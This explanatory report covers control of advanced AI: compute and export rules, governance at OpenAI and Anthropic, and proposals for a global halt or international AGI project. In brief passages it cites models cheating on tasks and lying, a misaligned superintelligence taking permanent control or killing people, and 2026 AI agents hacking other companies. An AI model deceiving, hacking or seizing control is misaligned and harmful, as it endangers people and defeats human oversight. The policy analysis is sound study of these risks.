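# Control of advanced AI: one national or global authority, or many competing developers

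## What control over AI consists of, and who has it now

Control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is as much a political problem as an engineering one, because somebody has to decide whether to build the most powerful systems, how to build them, when to release them and when to stop them. In late 2026 a handful of American companies make most of those decisions, and governments intervene mainly through the supply of computer chips. Some people want to keep roughly this arrangement, with many developers competing. Others want one national government, or several governments jointly, to take over the work, and still others want a treaty that halts it everywhere. Each proposal would take some decisions away from the people who now make them, so the proposals are hard to compare without knowing what those decisions are and who those people are.

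### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as humans do. *Superintelligence* is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Public usage is looser. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, announced a new chip rule in November, it used the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for hardware that data centres already run (BIS, 2026).

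Today's leading AI systems are *models*, programs whose behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers called *weights*. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the program's output. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run and alter it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download.

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI, and specialised chips supply most of it. Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. They measure a fleet of chips in H100-equivalents, which compare its computing power with that of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million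 TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend; a *misaligned* system pursues other aims. Alignment matters to every question of control, because authority over a developer gives little control over an AI system that the developer itself cannot control.

### Who gets chips

Nvidia, in California, is the largest designer of AI chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. Nvidia does not run factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits on silicon wafers and then joins the pieces to stacks of fast memory, a step called packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists three critical inputs: wafers, packaging and memory. TSMC provides the first two. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*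 (何, 2026). TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The governments in Washington, Taipei and The Hague can therefore each hold up the supply by refusing export licences.

The US government uses that power most. Chinese developers who could not buy the best American chips had been renting them remotely from data centres in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s, whereas a leading developer uses a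 million or more. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS, the export-control office, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

Enforcement of export controls has been uneven. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds recount reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control office. Leaks about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive followed. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years,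 effective immediately*. Eleven days later, the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

To estimate how much the American choice matters, Goujon and Reynolds compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement would double the ratio in 2027, from six to twelve. Under a looser bargain, in which Chinese firms rent openly from American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at seven in 2027 and fall to five or three by 2030. But by 2030 the ratio under strict enforcement could be anywhere from five to seventeen, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production, so Chinese industrial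 policy would matter as much as American licensing. China's production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

People disagree over these controls largely because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. AI already helps to write code and tune chips for the next generation of models. If it came to build its own successors without human help, this might cause an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in capability that gives the front-runner a decisive lead. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, and many American hawks expect something of the kind and want tight controls while America's lead in computing power lasts. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and others who share his view see such automation as one more step in ordinary progress, and think tighter controls would only hurry China towards self-reliance.

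Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 reported that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower figure for China, just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counts chips by the owner's nationality, regardless of where they are located, and excludes smuggled ones.

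Within the United States, ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most because of the chips it designs itself. Microsoft was a distant second with just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, followed by Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over one million. But several of the companies that build frontier models own hardly any chips. The table combines estimates of who uses the chips, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with information on who owns them, from its *AI Chip Owners*.

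| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
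| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The intervals for the top two developers overlap so much that either may have used the most compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. All these totals have grown since. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

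### Who may train

No US federal law requires a company to ask permission before it trains an AI model of any size. The company's management decides, within the limits of its money, electricity and chips, and very few can afford to train a frontier model. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI puts the company's planned spending on compute in 2026 at about $50 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts that company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

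Each company also decides for itself whether to train more slowly, and so far none is very willing to do so alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for speed limits on frontier development. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators in its offices without waiting for other companies, and will take the other measures only once the whole industry is bound by them.

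### Who holds the weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights mostly on other companies' machines, and some of those companies are rivals. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while its own laboratory competes with it. SpaceX now rents capacity to both.

American export law barely covers model weights at present. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created an export category for the weights of certain advanced models, as part of a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category, as Morrison Foerster notes. A chip going to a Chinese customer may still need an export licence, even though the weights of a model trained on such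 chips do not.

Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have instead published their models' weights for anyone to download. A developer that does this permanently gives up control over who can use the model. It cannot recall the copies or prevent others from training the safeguards out of them, though they still need chips to run a large model. How much this matters depends on how far these models trail the most advanced ones. Ahmed (2026) says in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, pointing to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Even with a nine-month lag, a model close to one that an American company withholds today could be free to download within about a year, if Chinese developers keep publishing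 weights.

Chinese developers may not be entirely free to decide whether their model weights go abroad. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that the draft covers installing restricted models on computers abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). If the ministry adopts the draft,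 the Chinese government will have a say over the export of new Chinese weights, a power the US government has just given up over American ones.

### Who decides on release

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or a designated alternative judges whether each new model is safe enough, after an internal group of staff has assessed its risks and recommended safeguards, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company's commercial arm, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and so must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The foundation owns 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share would preserve that power even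 if the foundation sold its whole stake. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring. These nine have to restrain a business whose success is also their responsibility. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but adds that outsiders can hardly judge it because the company is required to publish so little.

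Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, instead divides power mainly between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on almost all other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9% and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, and that if most of the founders cannot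 agree how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

On paper, the trust can outvote the founders on the board. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders can overrule it together with the employees, who vote as a separate class on certain matters. He also doubts that the trustees are the right people to stop a dangerous model. Four of the five seats are filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The group seems to Mowshowitz suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on a particular release, so presumably the executives decide unless the directors step in.

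The other three American developers belong to larger companies and answer to those companies' management. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. None of the three has an outside body with power over the board, like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust.

Governments elsewhere have more control. In China, developers have had to register public-facing generative models with the authorities before launch since August 2023. In the European Union, the AI Act has since 2 August 2026 allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine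 providers 3%*, August 2026). Providers still decide whether to launch a model, because they do not need the Commission's approval first. For the largest companies, 3% of turnover is far more than €15 million, but losing the European market would probably hurt them more than a fine.

### Who can order a shutdown

A company that keeps its weights private can stop a training run or withdraw a model from customers whenever its managers choose. The cloud companies that supply its computers could do the same by cutting off access, though their contracts presumably restrict when they may. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once copies have spread.

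It is less clear whether anyone could force unwilling managers to stop. OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so the episode did not test a safety shutdown. But it did show that a board may lack the support to enforce an order it has the legal right to give.

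Public authorities have only partial powers. The European Commission can bar a model from the European market, but the model can keep running elsewhere. The US government has issued an order against Anthropic's models, but no US statute written for AI yet gives it a general power to shut down a private developer's system. No international body can order a shutdown.

### Five arrangements, from competition to a halt

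Proposals for change move some of these five decisions to a higher authority, and they fall on a rough scale.

*Lightly regulated competition* is the least centralised arrangement. Each company decides what to train, holds its own weights, and chooses when to release a model and when to switch it off, while governments mainly decide who may buy chips. The United States in late 2026 is close to this.

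Under *licensed competition*, companies still compete and keep their weights, but a regulator must approve training above a certain size, release, or both. The regulator can usually also force a shutdown by withdrawing a licence it has granted. European law gives a regulator part of this power, because the Commission can act against a model already on sale, though it doesn't license the model first.

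A *national project* merges AGI development into one effort under one government's direction. Unlike in licensing, control of the weights passes to the state, which decides who can copy or run the model, though private firms may still supply the engineers and data centres. The state orders training and release itself instead of licensing them, and it has a strong reason to steer chips away from domestic rivals. This is the first arrangement on the scale with a *single authority*, one body with the final say over whether and how anyone builds AGI, in this case within one country's territory.

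In an *international project*, several governments jointly run the only body allowed to develop AGI. This body makes all the decisions that one government would make in a national project. Control over chips changes most in practice, because the member governments have to prevent anyone else, including their own companies and armed forces, from holding large stocks of them.

Under a *global halt*, a treaty forbids AI development beyond a set limit until stated conditions are met, so nobody may decide to train past that limit. Below it, companies might keep their weights and go on selling their models, so a halt could leave them freer in some respects than an international project would. The treaty subjects chips to inspection and requires anyone who crosses the limit to shut down. It also creates a sixth decision, because someone must declare the conditions met and allow development to resume.

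## The case for a global authority that halts AGI development

Supporters of a global halt want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence everywhere until somebody knows how to build it safely. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for the United States and China to adopt first and other countries to join later. The treaty would stop development before AGI, because AI that can do AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

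### The argument for a worldwide limit

The argument starts from the state of alignment research. Nobody can tell from a model's weights why it made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training, or adjust the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems, such as preventing users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or preventing models from cheating on tasks and lying. The hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

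Many people dispute this premise. Some developers hope to have AI do the alignment research. OpenAI had a team with this aim but has since disbanded it, and the approach is a focus of a team at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would already be dangerous. Others think the danger is overblown. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI and that engineers can design later systems to be controllable. The news site Zeteo paired Soares's (2026) call for immediate action, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, with an essay by Paris Marx, a technology critic who doubts the warnings.

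The case for a halt can hold even if disaster is uncertain. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, since nuclear regulators take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task, while the majority put it lower. Even a 10% risk from building superintelligence would justify a halt only if the halt reduced that risk by more than milder measures would and did not create comparable dangers of its own.

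Advocates of a halt also argue that one failure anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, cyberattacks or even engineered pandemics, but that a misaligned superintelligence might take control permanently. It might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or because its goals were incompatible with their survival. National borders would offer no protection. Some people who take such dangers seriously, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather strengthen the world's defences early than stop development.

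If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, a country cannot protect itself by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, less than the possible nine-month lag Ahmed reported in 2026. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These figures measure the time to reach today's frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is. But they explain why Scher and colleagues want the limit to cover every country.

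Supporters of a halt disagree about whether stopping alone is futile. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander favours a global pause but objects to campaigns that mainly urge developers to stop unilaterally. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional unilateral pause, in which a company would stop training frontier models, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. Irving has companies in mind, but a government could make the same offer, and either pause would last only if others joined.

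### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with the United States and China as its only members, and could act only when all members agreed. More countries could join, but the Council is meant to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, coordinating inspections and updating definitions. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

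Other signatories could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote on changes. Two governments would therefore hold the power in an authority with global reach. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI. They suggest that Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, accept inspections without being a party to the agreement, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

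### Limits on training and chips

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it beforehand and submit the code, data and estimated compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions, even above the 10²⁴ limit, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

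These limits are low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. About 30 had passed 10²⁵, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal. The treaty would therefore limit new training runs to far less compute than frontier models use, and a newcomer could not lawfully train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1.

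The draft treaty sets a low limit on training compute because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better methods keep increasing what the same compute can achieve. On the cited trend, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would then match one of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, about what DeepSeek-V3 took. The draft's safety margin has already shrunk, and any treaty signed now would need a lower limit to restore it.

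The treaty would also control where chips are kept, to stop developers from training in secret. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was being used for, the operator would have to switch it off. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

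Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 by working out how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the training limits. They also estimated how soon the authorities could register these clusters after the treaty took effect.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
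| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

At the same rate, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using in December 2025 would pass the limit in about ten minutes if they all worked on one run. A group with 16 chips would need two years, long enough to make cheating unattractive. But the draft treaty gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, which is inconsistent with the proposed timetable of two years for the smallest clusters. A hidden cluster of nearly 100 chips could finish a forbidden run in about four months. Inspectors would also have to find such clusters and tell what larger ones are doing, and whether they could is a separate problem.

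### Limits on research

The treaty would also restrict research into making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, training it across many scattered sites, and improving AI chips and the ways they are made. The technical body would class this work as either "controlled", which researchers could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which would be illegal to do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

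To enforce these rules, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, protect whistleblowers and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

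The precedents come mostly from nuclear weapons. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre kept the country's weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. Governments already controlled most nuclear expertise when these measures were introduced, whereas AI expertise is mainly in private companies and universities, and much of it is already public.

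### From diplomacy to force

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. If the answer did not satisfy it, the Council could order an inspection at 24 hours' notice. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the offender give up chips. Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.

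As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions: cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons and targets and stop once the threat had ended, and the Council would review its actions. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries outside the agreement, including any that had left it, would be subject to the same measures. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

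These enforcement steps are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Inspections need the Council's unanimous consent, so either country could block one on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and, ultimately, on threatening a nuclear-armed rival. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. They also acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

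### A staged start

Under the proposal, governments would work up to the full treaty in stages. First, the two countries would issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips. Second, they would set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. Third, they would negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them. The full treaty would come fourth, followed by work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe and, finally, its development under continued safeguards.

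Arms control has often grown this way, and the early steps are useful even if the later ones never happen. But the plan depends on American leadership. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would deny people useful AI capabilities, give up America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections could expose commercial or military secrets. An authoritarian government could exploit the controls on chips and researchers, though they argue that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse. They do not estimate the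 benefits lost, so a reader who expects great benefits soon and a small risk of extinction could agree with everything they say about alignment and still reject the treaty.

Advocates of halting now rather than later argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting for clear signs risks acting too late. Delay also lets chips spread more widely and gives governments time to build secret data centres. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, a limit on training is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to check what people do with existing models, which is much harder.

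This last point has grown more pressing. According to the August 2025 draft, running existing models would probably not speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The models of 2026 are far more capable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and that by July OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies. Although hacking is not AI research, a treaty that left such models running would need much closer supervision of their use than the draft assumed.

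If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, a treaty based on counting chips would also have to restrict research, because inspectors would need to look for ever smaller clusters. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. On that trend, in roughly four years a single home computer could do what takes 16 H100s today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut compute needs about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. They call research bans normally a bad idea, but at this pace a chip-counting treaty without one would fail within years.

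*Why not build defences instead?* Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may be able to attack computer networks before anyone has secured them. Superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought to guard against. The authors find it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology would be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. This is the most speculative of their reasons. It is easy to picture attackers outpacing defenders in computer security, but weapons that nobody has conceived can't count as evidence either way.

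### Who supports a prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both associated with MIRI, brought the argument to a wide audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues open their paper with that claim but argue that a much smaller risk would also justify a treaty.

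A much broader group signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports development. Early signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

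More than 50,000 people had signed within weeks. The latest count appears to be 134,015, which the Future of Life Institute gives in a 2026 list of open letters. An undated and presumably older version of the statement's own page gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatures are evidence of wide unease, but not of support for MIRI's treaty, because the statement doesn't mention compute limits, inspections or use of force. Such letters also don't necessarily change anything. The same institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the call had no effect on the industry's pace.

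Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September 2026, and he and Representative Greg Casar introduced it later that month. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which covers AGI and arguably some models already on sale. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reported that Sanders also wants a worldwide ban, with penalties comparable to those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

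In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban superintelligence in the UK and start British efforts towards an international agreement, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. More than 100 British lawmakers support the group's campaign. But Sobel's is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

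Other appeals in 2026 were more cautious. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). At the UN in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign by popular video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. People who back a slowdown might support the first stages of MIRI's plan, but they have not endorsed a ban.

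### How long a halt should last

Supporters also differ on when development could resume. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They expect a halt to last until alignment research has a long record of success and governments have dealt with dangers such as misuse, which could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. The superintelligence statement sets no period. Its second condition could prolong a prohibition even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, because the public might still not want it.

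Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asks each country to immediately halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself, and to require licences for other systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders would pause advanced AI only until a new federal regulator is operating, but would ban superintelligence permanently. The halt in MIRI's plan is meant to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe. Under a permanent ban, superintelligence would remain illegal even if they succeeded, unless lawmakers repealed the ban.

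## The case for one international AGI project

A halt doesn't settle who should build AGI once building it is allowed. Some people think governments should build it in a single joint project and forbid everyone else to try. A sole developer would have no rivals to outrun, so it could stop for months to study a worrying result, and no single country would own the AGI. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Scher and colleagues make a globally monitored project one of the conditions for ending their treaty. Other advocates would start with the project and skip the general halt.

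### MAGIC, the 2023 proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis made an early and strict version of this case in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). They argued that a model may gain dangerous abilities during training, so testing it afterwards is too late. Someone, they said, must monitor the training itself and be able to stop it. They concluded that all advanced training should happen in one facility, with a moratorium everywhere else.

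The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft treaty. Member states would order cloud companies, which already track their customers' usage, to refuse larger runs. They would also deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Researchers at the consortium's facility would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger systems only after finding one. Their first products would be narrow scientific tools, whose results all members would share.

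Hausenloy and colleagues propose very strict security. The site would be cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would accept monitoring of their private lives, prison for leaks and a ban on similar work after leaving. As evidence that such secrecy is possible, they cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb with about 130,000 people. But Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest.

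Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a single facility would try fewer approaches and might make slower progress on safety, and they allow for a network of up to ten laboratories instead. They also acknowledge that wide membership conflicts with secrecy, so most members would receive the benefits without seeing the research. They leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, adds an emergency system with which officials could halt training or withdraw models already in use, and regular drills to time how long that takes.

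### What Intelsat was

The philosopher William MacAskill instead starts with what the United States might accept. He sets out his plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts, a higher bar than matching people at cognitive work. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

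Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how Intelsat began. In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in space but led in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. The telephone company AT&T planned its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries. Congress instead created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build a global system with foreign partners. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed it and hired contractors to build the satellites. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time for the moon landing.

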